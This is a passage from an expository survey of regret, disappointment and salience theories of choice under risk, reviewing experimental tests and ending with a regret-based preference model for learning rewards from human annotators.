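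Distinguishing these two explanations requires the choices among A, B and C, because each measurement involves only two events. Baillon and colleagues found that prospect theory predicted those choices better, though not perfectly. They concluded that a realistic theory has to let the results within one option affect each other's weight, and that it may not need comparisons between options.

Loewenfeld reports that Andersson and colleagues failed to replicate the convex φ in 2023 with online workers. He also objects that the method gives people a reason to exaggerate, because each answer sets a prize in the next question, and that exaggerated answers would look like a convex φ. Baillon and colleagues had checked for this by repeating the first question at the end of the ladder. Participants gave much the same answer as they had the first time, when there were no earlier answers to exploit.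 Exaggeration therefore probably does not explain their result, but distorted probabilities still could.

### How splitting an event imitates regret

A juxtaposition effect occurs when people's choices change because of a change in which payoffs occur together. Starmer and Sugden (1989) tested for it using the common ratio effect, in which people switch to a riskier option when the chances of winning for both options shrink by the same factor. For example, someone may prefer a sure 3,000 to an 80% chance of 4,000, but prefer a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. Most theories attribute the switch to the change in probabilities. Starmer and Sugden separated the probabilities from the pairing of payoffs and found that the pairing systematically affected choices in the direction regret theory predicts.

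Four years later, Starmer and Sugden (1993) found a flaw in experiments like this one. Changing which payoffs occur together usually also changes the number of columns in the table that participants see. An outcome can gain weight because it appears in more columns, even if its total probability is the same. They called this an event-splitting effect. When they tested for the two effects separately, event-splitting accounted for most of the apparent juxtaposition effect.

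In the Allais paradox, one effect can look much like the other. In every row of the table below, the risky lottery has a 33% chance of paying 125 and the safer one has a 34% chance of paying 120. The rows differ only in whether one draw settles both lotteries and, as a result, in how many columns the display has.

| | One draw settles both (three columns) | Separate draws (four columns) |
|---|---|---|
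| Probabilities | 33%, 66%, 1% | 11%, 22%, 44%, 23% |
| Risky lottery | 125, 0, 0 | 125, 125, 0, 0 |
| Safer lottery | 120, 0, 120 | 120, 0, 0, 120 |

As in the earlier version of the paradox, a regret-sensitive person with φ(x) = x|x| chooses the safer lottery when a single draw determines the outcomes of both lotteries, and the riskier one when each lottery is drawn separately.

Someone who never compares the lotteries column by column can make the same switch as the regret-sensitive person if they are swayed by how often a payoff appears. Suppose they weight each column by the average of its true probability and one divided by the number of columns. With three columns, the risky lottery is worth 41.5 to them and the safer one 60.4. With four columns, the 125 appears twice instead of once, and the risky lottery is worth 51.9 and the safer one 50.4.

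Humphrey (1995), in *Regret Aversion or Event-Splitting Effects*, confirmed that event-splitting explained most of the apparent juxtaposition effect, whether or not participants had complete information. In later work he traced event-splitting mainly to people's liking for extra positive outcomes and their dislike of zeros, which is why Baillon and colleagues avoided zeros in their experiment. Starmer and Sugden considered the question still open, since their data showed a nonsignificant tendency towards a juxtaposition effect, and they suggested that the effect might be clearer in other problems.

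### Salience theory

Salience theory revived interest in how payoffs are paired across states in 2012. It explains much the same choices as regret theory, but by attention instead of emotion. Someone might turn down a gamble because they focus on the state in which it does much worse than the alternative, without thinking about how they would feel afterwards.

The theory ranks states by how striking the contrast between their payoffs is. One state is more striking than another if the range between its two payoffs contains the other's range. A contrast of a given size is also more striking between small payoffs than between large ones, so 0 against 10 stands out more than 100 against 110. A number δ between 0 and 1 describes how narrow the person's attention is. The theory multiplies the probability of the most striking state by δ, that of the next by δ², and so on, then rescales the results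 to sum to 1. If δ is 1, every state keeps its true probability and the person maximises expected utility.

In the earlier three-state example, A gives 1, 2 and 3 in states 1, 2 and 3, which are equally likely, while B gives 2, 3 and 1. State 3 is the most striking because its payoffs differ by 2. State 1 comes next because its gap of 1 is between smaller payoffs than the same gap in state 2. If δ is 0.7, the weights are about 0.46 for state 3, 0.32 for state 1 and 0.22 for state 2. A's average advantage is then 2 × 0.46 − 0.32 − 0.22, or about 0.4, so the person chooses A, as a person with a convex φ would.

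Regret theory and salience theory agree about so many choices that experiments on pairing test both at once. Expected feedback matters only in regret theory. The theories can also differ about an option that people can see but cannot choose. Salience theory implies that such an option might affect their choice by drawing attention, whereas regret theory implies that it should not, because nobody can regret failing to choose it.

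Several teams reported that pairing affected choices as salience theory predicts. Loewenfeld and Zheng (2024), in *Salience or event-splitting*, suspected that these teams had repeated the mistake of the 1980s. They gave 296 students in Beijing three versions of the Allais problem, including the one in the table above. For about half the students, the number of columns in the display changed with the pairing, as in the earlier studies. The others always saw five columns, and each payoff of each lottery appeared in the same number of columns, with the same probabilities, whether or not the lotteries shared a draw.

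Both theories imply that the Allais paradox should be more common with separate draws. In the group whose columns changed, it was much more common with separate draws in all three versions of the problem. In the group that always saw five columns, separate draws made the paradox 11 percentage points more common in one version, barely changed its frequency in another and made it 14 points less common in the third. The average effect of pairing was about −1 point and statistically indistinguishable from zero, while event-splitting added 34 points. The 11- and 14-point effects were both statistically significant, so pairing may matter in particular problems, but a convex φ cannot explain effects in opposite directions.

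The same students also chose between lotteries with equal means and equal variances, one with its unusual result on the low side and the other with it on the high side. The evidence from these choices is less consistent. When the number of columns changed, Loewenfeld and Zheng found the opposite of what an earlier German study had reported. They could not explain the discrepancy, although their design was close to the original. Ostermair's *Investigating the empirical validity of salience theory* (2021) repeated the study online and reproduced its result, as did the original researchers. But when the displays were comparable, none of the three teams found the effect salience theory predicts, and Ostermair found a significant effect in the opposite direction.

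### A direct choice between A and B

The simplest test of whether pairing matters is to offer people a choice between A and B from the three-state example. Both options give the same three payoffs with the same probabilities, so expected utility theory and prospect theory both imply indifference, and even a slight sensitivity to pairing should show up. Regret theory and salience theory imply a choice of A, which pays much more than B in one state and slightly less in the other two. Each option pays a different amount in each state, so event-splitting cannot affect the choice.

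Loewenfeld and Zheng (2025) ran this test in *Uncovering Correlation Sensitivity in Decision Making Under Risk* and found that people leaned towards B on the whole. The account in Loewenfeld's thesis covers one laboratory experiment and two online experiments, with 919 participants and more than 18,000 choices. Most participants showed no sensitivity to pairing. About 17% consistently chose the option that wins more often, even after the experimenters had raised every payoff of the other option enough to make it plainly better. A statistical procedure that grouped participants by their pattern of choices found no group that chose as regret theory predicts.

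These 17% resemble the people in Fishburn's example who prefer the option that wins in more states. Their φ would have to be concave, but a concave φ does not explain the Allais paradox or why people buy both insurance and lottery tickets, and regret theory was adopted mainly because it could explain these.

Loewenfeld and Zheng also asked whether people compare payoffs because the payoffs will occur together or only because a table shows them together. In one treatment, the two lotteries always paid the same amount as each other, but the table lined up unequal payoffs in its columns. Comparing payoffs within columns could still affect choices, but regret could not, because neither lottery could turn out better than the other. About 9% of participants consistently favoured the lottery that looked better in more columns. In another treatment, the payoffs in each column were equal, and participants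 had to look across columns to see which payoffs would occur together. There, 22% consistently favoured the lottery that would more often pay the higher amount. Some people therefore seem to care about what they would have got from the other lottery, but they care more about how often they would get less than about how much less they would get.

It is unclear why they do. They may have a concave φ, so that the size of a gap still matters somewhat, or they may simply prefer whichever option is more likely to pay more, which economists call probability dominance. If A's single win kept growing, someone with a concave φ would eventually switch to A, while someone who follows probability dominance would stay with B. *Correlation sensitivity* (Loewenfeld and Zheng, 2024) reports a further laboratory experiment designed to separate these explanations.

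A recent study, however, found some support for the older theories. In *Essays in Preferences under Uncertainty*, Songyu He (2024) derived axioms that characterise regret theory and salience theory and tested them online with 800 participants. The choices supported both theories in the aggregate, although between 39% and 72% of participants violated the main hypotheses. The support for regret theory does not conflict with Loewenfeld and Zheng's results, because the regret axiom requires only that equal differences in utility produce equal regret, which is as true of a linear φ as of a convex one. The two studies do disagree on whether one large difference outweighs several small ones that add up to it, which the salience axioms address. Loewenfeld and Zheng's test needs fewer assumptions, because participants make a single choice between two options with identical payoffs and probabilities.

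### Expecting to learn the other result

The best evidence that people anticipate regret comes from experiments that vary which outcomes they expect to learn. Zeelenberg and colleagues published the best-known ones in 1996. Participants chose between a safer gamble and a riskier one that they had found about equally attractive. Everyone expected to learn the result of the gamble they chose. Regardless of their choice, some also expected to learn the result of the riskier gamble, and others the result of the safer one.

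People who would see the riskier gamble's result whichever gamble they chose picked the riskier one more often, and people who would see the safer gamble's result whichever they chose picked the safer one more often. Both groups tended to avoid the choice that might have shown them that the other gamble paid more. One would expect this pattern from Bell's work on unknown results, and neither expected utility theory nor salience theory explains it. Curiosity would have had the opposite effect, because a person who will see the riskier gamble's result anyway can see both results by choosing the safer one.

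These experiments support the claim that people anticipate regret and act on it, but they provide little evidence about the shape of φ. Anyone who dislikes learning that they missed a better outcome should choose this way, whether the pain grows faster or more slowly than the amount they missed. The effect also appeared between gambles that were already almost equally attractive, where a weak motive is enough to determine the choice, so the experiments don't show that regret would outweigh a large difference in expected value.

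Loewenfeld and Zheng also tested whether people are sensitive to regret only when they expect to see results immediately, by giving participants immediate feedback on some choices between A and B but not on others. Because each option paid three different amounts, participants who learned their own payoff could work out which state had occurred and therefore what the other option would have paid. Feedback had no effect on how people responded to the pairing of payoffs, and the estimate was precise. This is strong evidence against the idea that φ becomes convex when people expect to see the result. The design differs from that of the 1996 experiments, however, because participants who received feedback could work out both results whichever option they chose, and so could not avoid the comparison.

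## Disappointment theory and its tests

People feel disappointment when the option they chose turns out worse than they expected, whereas regret comes from comparing that option with the one they turned down. In disappointment theory, people therefore compare results within a single option. Baillon and colleagues' experiment on cycles favoured this kind of theory.

An example adapted from Zeelenberg and colleagues separates the two feelings. Five states of the world are equally likely, and a person has chosen one of two options:

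| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 | State 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | $0 | $250 | $100 | $100 | $50 |
| Rejected | $250 | $100 | $100 | $0 | $50 |

In state 5 the person gets $50 from an option whose payoffs average $100, so they are disappointed. They have nothing to regret, because the rejected option would also have paid $50. If the rejected option had paid $200 in state 5, they would feel regret as well.

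People seem to distinguish regret from disappointment. Zeelenberg and his colleagues gave participants a story in which a person's choices and events beyond their control both contributed to a bad outcome, and asked how it could have gone better. Imagining different choices amplified regret, while imagining different circumstances amplified disappointment. In a study of dissatisfied customers, those who regretted their choice of service provider tended to switch, whereas those who were disappointed complained to the provider and told other people about it.

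### Comparing a result with the average

Bell (1985), in *Disappointment in Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, points out that someone may be much happier to win $10,000 as the top prize in a lottery than to receive $10,000 as the lowest prize. In his model, disappointment is proportional to how far a result falls below the option's average payoff, and elation is proportional to how far it rises above it. Suppose a gamble pays x with probability p and a smaller amount y otherwise. Winning beats the average by (1 − p)(x − y), and losing falls short of it by p(x − y). If a unit of elation is worth e and a unit of disappointment costs d, the gamble is worth

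px + (1 − p)y − (d − e)p(1 − p)(x − y)

A person who minds disappointment more than they enjoy elation (d > e) will pay a premium to avoid the gamble. Bell suggests that such a person may also care how a lottery is resolved. If a single draw decides a one in four chance of $100, the last term lowers the lottery's value by 18.75(d − e). If the person has to win two coin flips in a row, and their expectations adjust after the first flip, the reduction is 25(d − e), because winning the first flip raises their hopes for the second.

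Loomes and Sugden (1986), in *Disappointment and Dynamic Consistency in Choice under Uncertainty*, proposed a model in which the effect need not be proportional to the gap. An option is worth the average, over its possible results, of

u + D(u − ū)

where u is the utility of a result and ū is the option's average utility. D is the disappointment function. It adds something for elation if the result beats the average, subtracts something for disappointment if it falls short, and is zero if the two are equal. Loomes and Sugden assume that D(−x) = −D(x) and that D is convex for positive gaps, as they did for φ in regret theory. If D is linear, elation and disappointment cancel out on average, and the person simply maximises expected utility.

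The likely small win that a regret-averse person refuses pays +1 with probability 0.9 and −8 with probability 0.1, so its average is 0.1. Winning is 0.9 above the average and losing is 8.1 below it. With D(x) = kx|x|, where k sets the strength of the feeling, the gamble is worth

0.1 + k(0.9 × 0.9² − 0.1 × 8.1²) = 0.1 − 5.83k

A sure 0 cannot disappoint, so its value is 0, and the person refuses the gamble once k exceeds about 0.017. The long shot that pays +8 with probability 0.1 and −1 otherwise is worth −0.1 + 5.83k, so the person accepts it once k exceeds the same threshold. Disappointment, like regret, can therefore explain why people buy both insurance and lottery tickets, and we cannot tell from a choice between either gamble and a sure 0 which of the two feelings influenced it.

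For any gamble with two results, the D term in this example equals kp(1 − p)(1 − 2p)(x − y)². It lowers the gamble's value if the better result has more than an even chance and raises it if the chance is less than even. People expect to win a likely prize, so missing it disappoints them more than missing an unlikely one.

The squared form gives absurd answers when the gaps are large. With k = 1, a 90% chance of 13 and a 10% chance of 0 is worth 11.7 − 12.2, or about −0.5, so the person would turn down a gamble with no possible loss. Keeping the slope of D below 1 prevents this. Chauveau and Nalpas, in *A Theory of Disappointment*, derive a version of the model from axioms about preference and restrict it to avoid the same problem.

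### Telling disappointment from regret by choices

Regret theory produces a cycle among three options that each pay 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability. Disappointment theory gives all three the same value, however their payoffs line up across states. Each has an average of 2, so the gaps are −1, 0 and +1, and D(−1) cancels D(1). Disappointment theory also rules out cycles over any other options, because each option has a single value that does not depend on what else is available. The logistic model can therefore represent a disappointment-averse annotator's ranking, as long as an option's score can depend on the whole range of its possible results. An average of rewards is not enough, because it leaves out D.

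The theories also disagree about the Allais paradox. With the same utilities as before (0, 1 and 1.2) and k = 2, disappointment theory gives these values (k depends on the unit of utility, so this 2 is not comparable with the 0.017 above):

| | Safer option | Riskier option | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure million against the gamble | 1 | 0.997 | Safer |
| 11% chance of one million against 10% chance of five million | 0.263 | 0.327 | Riskier |

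In the first problem, the person would be bitterly disappointed to get nothing from a gamble that almost always pays at least a million. In the second, they expect little from either lottery, so getting nothing would disappoint them less. Unlike the regret explanation, this reasoning applies whether one ticket settles both lotteries or each has its own draw. Loewenfeld and Zheng's Allais experiment, in which pairing had almost no average effect, fits disappointment theory better than regret theory on this point. But it also fits any other theory in which only probabilities matter, including ones without emotions.

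This contrast suggests how to test for each feeling separately. If an experiment changes which payoffs occur together but keeps each option's probabilities the same, the change should matter only to a person who feels regret. Only a person who feels disappointment should respond to a change in a payoff that both options give in the same state. Most early evidence against expected utility theory came from experiments that were not designed to test either idea, so Loomes and Sugden (1987), in *Testing for Regret and Disappointment in Choice under Uncertainty*, designed one to detect both effects and compare their importance. Their study came six years before Starmer and Sugden's work on event-splitting, so any effect of pairing payoffs in data from this period may partly reflect how the experimenters displayed the options.

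### Other reference points

In Gul's (1991) *A Theory of Disappointment Aversion*, a result is disappointing if it is worse than the option's certainty equivalent, the sure amount that the person finds exactly as good as the option, and elating if it is better. The person acts as if they multiplied the probability of each disappointing result by 1 + β, rescaled all the probabilities to sum to 1, and then took the expected utility. A person with β = 0 maximises expected utility, and one with a positive β is averse to disappointment. The model is appealing because it adds only one parameter, β, to expected utility theory, and a positive β is enough to allow the Allais paradox.

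The certainty equivalent depends on which results are disappointing and vice versa, so we can find it by assuming which results are disappointing and then checking the assumption. Suppose a gamble pays 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability, utility equals money, β = 1 and only the 1 is disappointing. The gamble is then worth (2 × 1 + 2 + 3)/4 = 1.75. The assumption holds, because 1 is below 1.75 while 2 and 3 are above it and therefore elating. In Loomes and Sugden's model, the 2 causes neither disappointment nor elation, because it equals the average.

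In Gul's model, a person refuses the likely small win if β is above 0.125 but accepts the long shot only if β is below about −0.11, so no single β produces both choices.

Chauveau and Nalpas also object that Gul's model depends mainly on how likely disappointment is and too little on how bad the disappointing result would be. Suppose utility equals money and β = 1. An 80% chance of $4,000 is then worth the same as a sure $2,667. Now suppose the person has a 75% chance of getting $4,000 outright and otherwise gets one of these two options. The gamble becomes a 95% chance of $4,000 and a 5% chance of nothing, while the sure amount becomes a 75% chance of $4,000 and a 25% chance of $2,667. Gul's formula values the first at $3,619 and the second at $3,467, so the person would choose the first and risk getting nothing. Chauveau and Nalpas think most people would prefer the second, where the worst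 result is still $2,667. Loomes and Sugden's formula allows this preference because D depends on the size of the shortfall. The objection rests on intuition about what people would do, not on an experiment.

Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin published the most influential recent theory in 2006. In their theory, as Heffetz (2018) explains in *Are Reference Points Merely Lagged Beliefs Over Probabilities?*, a person compares a result with every result they had recently expected, each weighted by its probability. Each unit of gain adds η and each unit of loss subtracts ηλ. If λ is greater than 1, losses weigh more than gains, which economists call loss aversion. Someone who gets 2 from the gamble above feels a gain relative to the 1 and a loss relative to the 3, and a loss-averse person finds this mixture unpleasant. For a gamble with two results that the person fully expected to play, the formula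 is the same as Bell's, with η(λ − 1) in place of d − e.

| Model | What the person compares a result with | Can one person refuse the likely small win and accept the long shot? |
|---|---|---|
| Bell | The average payoff | No |
| Loomes and Sugden | The average utility | Yes |
| Gul | The option's certainty equivalent | No |
| Kőszegi and Rabin | Every result they expected | No |

The last column applies when payoffs are measured in units of utility, as in the examples. Any of the models can fit both choices if the utility function has a suitable shape.

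### How people rate wins and losses

*Decision Affect Theory* (Mellers, Schwartz and colleagues, 1997) measured the feelings directly. In the first experiment, 67 people at Berkeley watched a pointer spin on a pie chart showing a gamble's odds. When the pointer stopped, they rated their feelings from −50 (extremely disappointed) to 50 (extremely elated). They had not chosen the gamble, so they had no rejected option to regret.

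How people felt about a result depended on how likely it had been. On average, they rated winning $56.70 at 36 when the chance of winning was 94%, and at 46 when it was 9%. An unexpected win of $5.40 felt better than an expected win of $9.70. Receiving nothing felt pleasant to people who had avoided a loss and unpleasant to those who had missed a prize, and both feelings were stronger when the result was a surprise.

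In a second experiment, 47 people played gambles in which every result was a win or a loss. They rated a win of $8 at 26 if they could have lost $32 instead, but at 0 if they could have won $32. They rated a loss of $8 at 3 if they could have lost $32, so losing $8 could feel slightly better than winning $8.

Mellers and colleagues explain these ratings with a formula much like Loomes and Sugden's. A person who gets a when they might have got b feels

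u(a) + (1 − s)g(u(a) − u(b))

where s is how likely a seemed to them, and g plays the part of D. This left less than 1% of the variation in average ratings unexplained in each experiment. The fit is less impressive than it sounds, because the formula had 20 adjustable parameters for 100 averages in the first experiment and 156 in the second. But the effects of surprise and of the missed result are large and visible in the raw ratings, and they are the best-established part of disappointment theory.

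The shape of g is less certain. In the first experiment, g rose slightly faster than in proportion to the gap, with exponents of 1.16 for elation and 1.20 for disappointment, which agrees with Loomes and Sugden's assumption that g is convex. In the second, the size of the gap hardly mattered. People felt elated if they got the better of the two results and disappointed if they got the worse, with fitted values of 29 and −41. Disappointment was therefore stronger than elation, which fits Bell's model when d is greater than e but contradicts Loomes and Sugden's assumption that the two are symmetric.

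The participants in the second experiment also chose between pairs of these gambles. Predictions that they would pick the gamble with the better expected feeling correlated 0.89 with their choices, while predictions that they would avoid the gamble that could make them feel worst correlated only 0.20. However, expected utility predicts most of the same choices, and the correlation with expected feelings falls to 0.26 once the contribution of expected utility is removed. The mathematics explains some of this overlap. If g were symmetric, elation and disappointment would cancel in the average, and a person could have strong feelings about every result and still make exactly the choices that expected utility theory recommends.

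*Emotion-based choice* (Mellers, Schwartz and Ritov, 1999) developed this into a general theory in which people choose the option with the greatest expected pleasure. *Regret in economic and psychological theories of choice* (Connolly and Butler, 2006) reports an independent experiment in which 50 students playing lotteries for real money were asked how they expected to feel about each possible result. Their answers were reliable and modestly predicted their choices, but did not fit the specific assumptions of the economic models well. Connolly and Butler suggest that people may anticipate feeling broadly good or bad, rather than anticipating regret and disappointment separately.

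People also protect themselves from disappointment in other ways. In one experiment that Zeelenberg and colleagues describe, psychology students took a test and estimated their scores twice, once straight afterwards and once just before hearing the result. Students who had been told that the test predicted success as a psychologist lowered their second estimate, while those told that it predicted success as a lawyer, for whom the result mattered less, did not. This fits poorly with models that treat a person's expectation as the mathematical average, because people can evidently adjust what they expect to feel better later.

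### Does one number describe disappointment aversion?

Gul's model is the easiest to test, because a person's β should be the same in every gamble. In earlier tests, some researchers found that choices violated the model's central assumption that mixing two options cannot produce something better or worse than both. Others attributed most of the violations to random error.

*Eliciting Gul's Theory of Disappointment Aversion by the Tradeoff Method* (Abdellaoui and Bleichrodt, 2007) measured β several times for each person. It used existing data from 40 French students asked about money and 51 Spanish students asked about years of life. Each participant's answers first established a series of outcomes equally spaced in utility, much like the one in the later tests of regret theory. For money, the next step was to find the probability at which a gamble between the highest and lowest outcomes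 was as good as receiving a given outcome in the series for certain.

Suppose a person finds the middle rung as good as a 60% chance of the top rung and a 40% chance of the bottom. The middle rung is worth half the distance from bottom to top, so the person gives the 60% chance a weight of one half. In Gul's model this implies a β of 0.5. Asking about other rungs changes the probability of the better result, but β should stay at 0.5 apart from errors.

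It did not. The table shows the percentage of participants with a positive β, with the chance of the better result rising from left to right. The five chances for life-years were 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 90%, while those for money varied from person to person.

| | Lowest chance | | Middle | | Highest chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money gains | 37.5 | 57.5 | 75 | 90 | 97.5 |
| Money losses | 5 | 22.5 | 40 | 52.5 | 72.5 |
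| Life-years | 4.2 | 25.6 | 74.5 | 83.7 | 91.3 |

The tests rejected a constant β for gains, losses and life-years (p < 0.001 for each). Participants became more averse to disappointment as the better result became more likely, which makes sense if people get attached only to results they expect. Bell's model cannot explain this change because it implies that a person either underweights every probability or overweights every probability. Abdellaoui and Bleichrodt considered several models, and only Loomes and Sugden's implies the change. They add that their method was not designed for that model, so a good fit is only tentative support.

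One number in the table suggests that even Loomes and Sugden's model needs a change. When both results are equally likely and D is symmetric, elation and disappointment cancel exactly, so β should be zero. Random errors would then make β positive for about half of the participants, but 74.5% had a positive β for life-years at a 50% chance. This measurement is valid even if Loomes and Sugden are right about everything else, because the ladder for life-years used only 50% chances. Together with the ratings that Mellers and her colleagues collected, this suggests that D is steeper for disappointment than for elation. However, the evidence comes from fewer than 50 students answering hypothetical questions.

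Probability weighting in later prospect theory could also explain the whole pattern, because it would make β rise in the same way without any disappointment. Varying the stakes could distinguish the two explanations. Under disappointment theory with a convex D, the distortion should grow as the gap between the results widens, whereas prospect theory's weights depend only on the probabilities. Without such a test, choices that fit disappointment theory are weak evidence that a person anticipated disappointment.

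### Changing what people expect

A more direct approach is to change people's expectations and see whether they behave differently. Most of this research has used two kinds of experiment, one that gives people something to trade and one that gives them a tedious job.

In a trading experiment, a participant receives a mug and learns the chance that the experimenter will let them swap it for a pen. Suppose η = 1 and λ = 3. A participant who expects to keep the mug will count giving it up as a loss, and will keep it if it is worth at least half as much to them as the pen. But a participant who is almost certain to be able to swap can plan to do so and expect to own the pen. If they adopt the best plan that they would actually carry out, they will keep the mug only if they like it more than the pen. People's attachment to what they own should therefore fade as the chance of a swap approaches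 certainty. If people compared results with what they own, the chance of a swap would make no difference.

Two teams tested this prediction with designs equivalent under the theory. Ericson and Fuster found support for it in 2011, but Heffetz and List did not in 2014. Heffetz later suggested that participants' expectations had not had time to sink in. Someone who learns that they will not get a long-awaited $100 may believe it immediately and still feel the loss five minutes later, and laboratory experiments often last no longer than that. He therefore had participants watch repeated demonstrations of the odds. This moved behaviour towards the theory's predictions in two trading experiments with 480 people, but not in two experiments on paid work, with 127 and 120 people.

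The first study of paid work supported the theory. Abeler, Falk and colleagues (2009), in *Reference Points and Effort Provision*, manipulated how much people expected to earn and found that those with higher expectations worked longer and earned more. In 2012, Gill and Prowse used disappointment aversion to explain how hard people worked in a competition. Later results were less favourable. Heffetz reports that in 2016 Camerer and colleagues replicated the 2009 finding only weakly, with a much larger sample. Gneezy, Goette and colleagues (2017), in *The Limits of Expectations-Based Reference Dependence*, found that effort did not rise steadily with expectations, as the theory predicts it should. Heffetz concluded that the task in these experiments, counting items in tables, might be a poor test of the theory.

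Campos-Mercade, Goette and colleagues (2026), in *De Gustibus and Disputes about Reference Dependence*, give a different explanation. All these tests assumed that everyone is loss-averse, but some people are gain-seeking, meaning that gains affect them more than losses do. Gill and Prowse's estimates imply that 17% of their participants were gain-seeking. The theory predicts that these people react to a change in expectations in the opposite direction, so averaging everyone together can hide the effect.

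They tested this with 500 people who transcribed blurry Greek text and 1,024 who took part in a trading experiment. The Greek task first measured each person's attitude to gains and losses. Participants chose how much work to do for a fixed rate, such as $0.20 per task, and for an uncertain rate with the same average, such as an even chance of $0.30 or $0.10. The more tasks a person does at the uncertain rate, the larger the gap between the high and low possible earnings, so loss-averse people should do less work at that rate.

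The participants then made two more choices about how much to work. In both, they had a 50% chance of receiving $0.20 per task and a 50% chance of receiving a payment that did not depend on their work. In the low-expectations condition, the second 50% was made up of a 45% chance of $0 and a 5% chance of $20. The high-expectations condition swapped these two chances. Expected utility theory implies that people will do the same amount of work in both conditions, since an extra dollar of earnings always has a 50% chance of being paid.

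Kőszegi and Rabin's theory gives a different answer. Suppose someone has η = 1 and λ = 2, settles on a plan and expects to carry it out. In the low condition, earning more widens the gap between their earnings and the $0 they are likely to receive instead, so an extra dollar is worth 0.3 to them. In the high condition, earning more narrows the gap between their earnings and the likely $20, so an extra dollar is worth 0.7. For a gain-seeking person with λ = 0.5, the values are 0.6 in the low condition and 0.4 in the high one, so this person should work less when expectations are high. If a quarter of the group were like this and the rest had λ = 2, the average difference between conditions would be 0.25 instead of 0.4, and an experiment would need a larger sample to detect it.

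About a quarter of the participants in each experiment were gain-seeking. Changes in expectations had larger effects on people who were more loss-averse. Campos-Mercade and colleagues conclude that the earlier failures came from assuming that everyone is alike. They would have found little or no support for the theory in their own data if they had assumed the same.

This is the strongest evidence so far that expectations can change choices in the way disappointment theories imply, but it does not settle the dispute. Gain-seeking people reacted in the opposite direction from everyone else, as the theory predicts, in only one of the two experiments. In the other, they reacted in the same direction, though less strongly. The effect sizes also differed from the theory's predictions in both experiments. Campos-Mercade and colleagues suspect that attention, limited ability to reason through the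 options, and attachment to what people already have also affected choices.

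## Regret as lost advantage in reward learning

In regret theory, people compare the result they got with what the rejected option would have given. In disappointment theory, they compare it with what they had expected from the option they chose. Knox and colleagues (2022) instead define regret as a property of the action, which does not depend on how things turn out afterwards. They derived this definition for deterministic tasks, then adjusted it for stochastic ones.

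### From lost value to lost advantage

If nothing happens by chance, an action in a given state s always brings the same reward r and leads to the same next state s′. The robot's position was worth V*(s) before the action. Afterwards the robot has r and a position worth V*(s′). The regret of the step is the value lost in between:

V*(s) − [r + V*(s′)]

An optimal action loses nothing, so its regret is 0, and any other action has a positive regret. The regret of a segment is the sum over its steps. The value of each state in the middle appears twice in this sum, once as the end of a step and once as the start of the next, with opposite signs. These values cancel, which leaves

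regret of a segment = V*(start) − partial return − V*(end)

Partial return is therefore one of three parts of regret, and the other two depend on where the segment began and where it ended. Knox and colleagues show why these matter with two clips of a car near a brick wall. In one clip, the car speeds towards the wall until just before it crashes. In the other, the car is about to crash at the start but ends up with only a scrape. Only the second clip contains a penalty, so an annotator who judged by partial return would prefer the first. Suppose that the penalty is 5 for a scrape and 100 for a crash, that the first car can no longer avoid the crash when its clip ends, and that a scrape was the best outcome available to the second car. The table gives the regret of both clips, along with that of the two segments from the corridor whose exit is in cell 0.

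| Segment | V*(start) | Partial return | V*(end) | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot walks from cell 3 to cell 1 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 |
| Robot walks from cell 3 to cell 5 | −3 | −2 | −5 | 4 |
| Car escapes with a scrape | −5 | −5 | 0 | 0 |
| Car speeds towards the wall | 0 | 0 | −100 | 100 |

The two models agree when both segments start in the same state and run until the task is over. The end states are then worth 0 and the start values cancel, so the comparison depends only on the partial returns.

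When outcomes are random, this formula can rate a suboptimal action above the optimal one. Suppose a robot must choose between a safe action worth 0 and a gamble that wins 8 or loses 10 with equal chances. The gamble is worth −1 on average, so the safe action is optimal and V* is 0. But if the robot gambles and wins, its regret is 0 − 8 − 0 = −8, which is better than the optimal action's regret of 0.

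Knox and colleagues fix this by removing luck. The luck term of a step is r + V*(s′) − Q*(s, a), which is what the robot ended up with minus what its action a was worth on average. Adding it to the regret of the step gives

V*(s) − [r + V*(s′)] + [r + V*(s′)] − Q*(s, a) = V*(s) − Q*(s, a) = −A*(s, a)

Everything that depends on the actual result cancels. The winning gambler had luck of 8 − (−1) = 9, so its regret is −8 + 9 = 1. The losing gambler had luck of −9, so its regret is 10 − 9 = 1, the amount both gave up by gambling. Summing regret over the steps gives the negated sum of optimal advantages. The preference model uses this total, with its sign reversed, as the score in the logistic formula.

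In a deterministic environment, the luck term is always 0 and the two definitions are the same. Otherwise they describe different annotators, because the first definition counts luck. With its sign reversed, it is the change in expected return. Knox and colleagues (2023) describe the first definition as suited to preferences about outcomes and the second as suited to preferences about decisions.

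### What the model assumes about annotators

Like most preference models, this one assumes that choices follow the logistic rule, which economists and psychologists also call the Luce–Shepard choice rule.

The regret model also assumes that annotators recognise optimal behaviour. This becomes less plausible as tasks get harder, since a chess beginner may mistake a brilliant sacrifice for a blunder. Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026) object in *SP3O* that annotators who don't know the optimal policy cannot meaningfully estimate how far an action falls short of it. They propose scoring a segment by its reward plus an estimate of the reward that the policy shown in it would receive afterwards. An annotator then only has to imagine the agent continuing to behave as it has. Marklund and Van Roy (2024) raise the related problem in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* that recovering the reward from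 such labels requires annotators to have correct beliefs about the environment.

The third assumption is that annotators prefer good decisions to lucky ones. Under this assumption, they would rank a person who declined a bad lottery ticket above one who bought it and won. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge by either the decision or the outcome, and that training and the labelling interface influence which they do. They suggest the first formula, which includes the effect of luck, for annotators who judge by outcomes.

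### What unlimited labels would reveal

Even a preference model that described people perfectly could be a poor basis for learning, because two reward functions with different optimal policies might produce the same labels. Knox and colleagues ask whether each model is identifiable. They assume that annotators follow the model exactly and label every possible pair of segments of some length infinitely often. The model is identifiable if every reward function that best fits these labels has the same optimal policies as the true reward function.

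The regret model passes this test, and the proof depends on regret having a minimum of 0. A segment reaches that minimum only if all its actions are optimal, so the optimal segments tie for first place when we rank all segments by the labels. A reward function that fits perfectly reproduces the same choice probabilities, so it ranks the same segments first. Because the data include every possible segment, these top segments contain every optimal action in every state. An optimal policy is one that takes only such actions, so the fitted reward and the true reward have the same optimal policies.

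This argument depends only on the ranking, so it holds whether annotators sometimes err or always pick the segment with less regret. It also holds if the analyst does not know the discount factor, which sets how much less a reward counts the later it comes.

Partial return has no such fixed maximum to mark the optimal segments. The earlier choice between a safe 0 and an even gamble on a prize or a loss of 10 shows the consequence. Annotators who never err would give these rankings:

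| Prize | Ranking by partial return | Ranking by regret |
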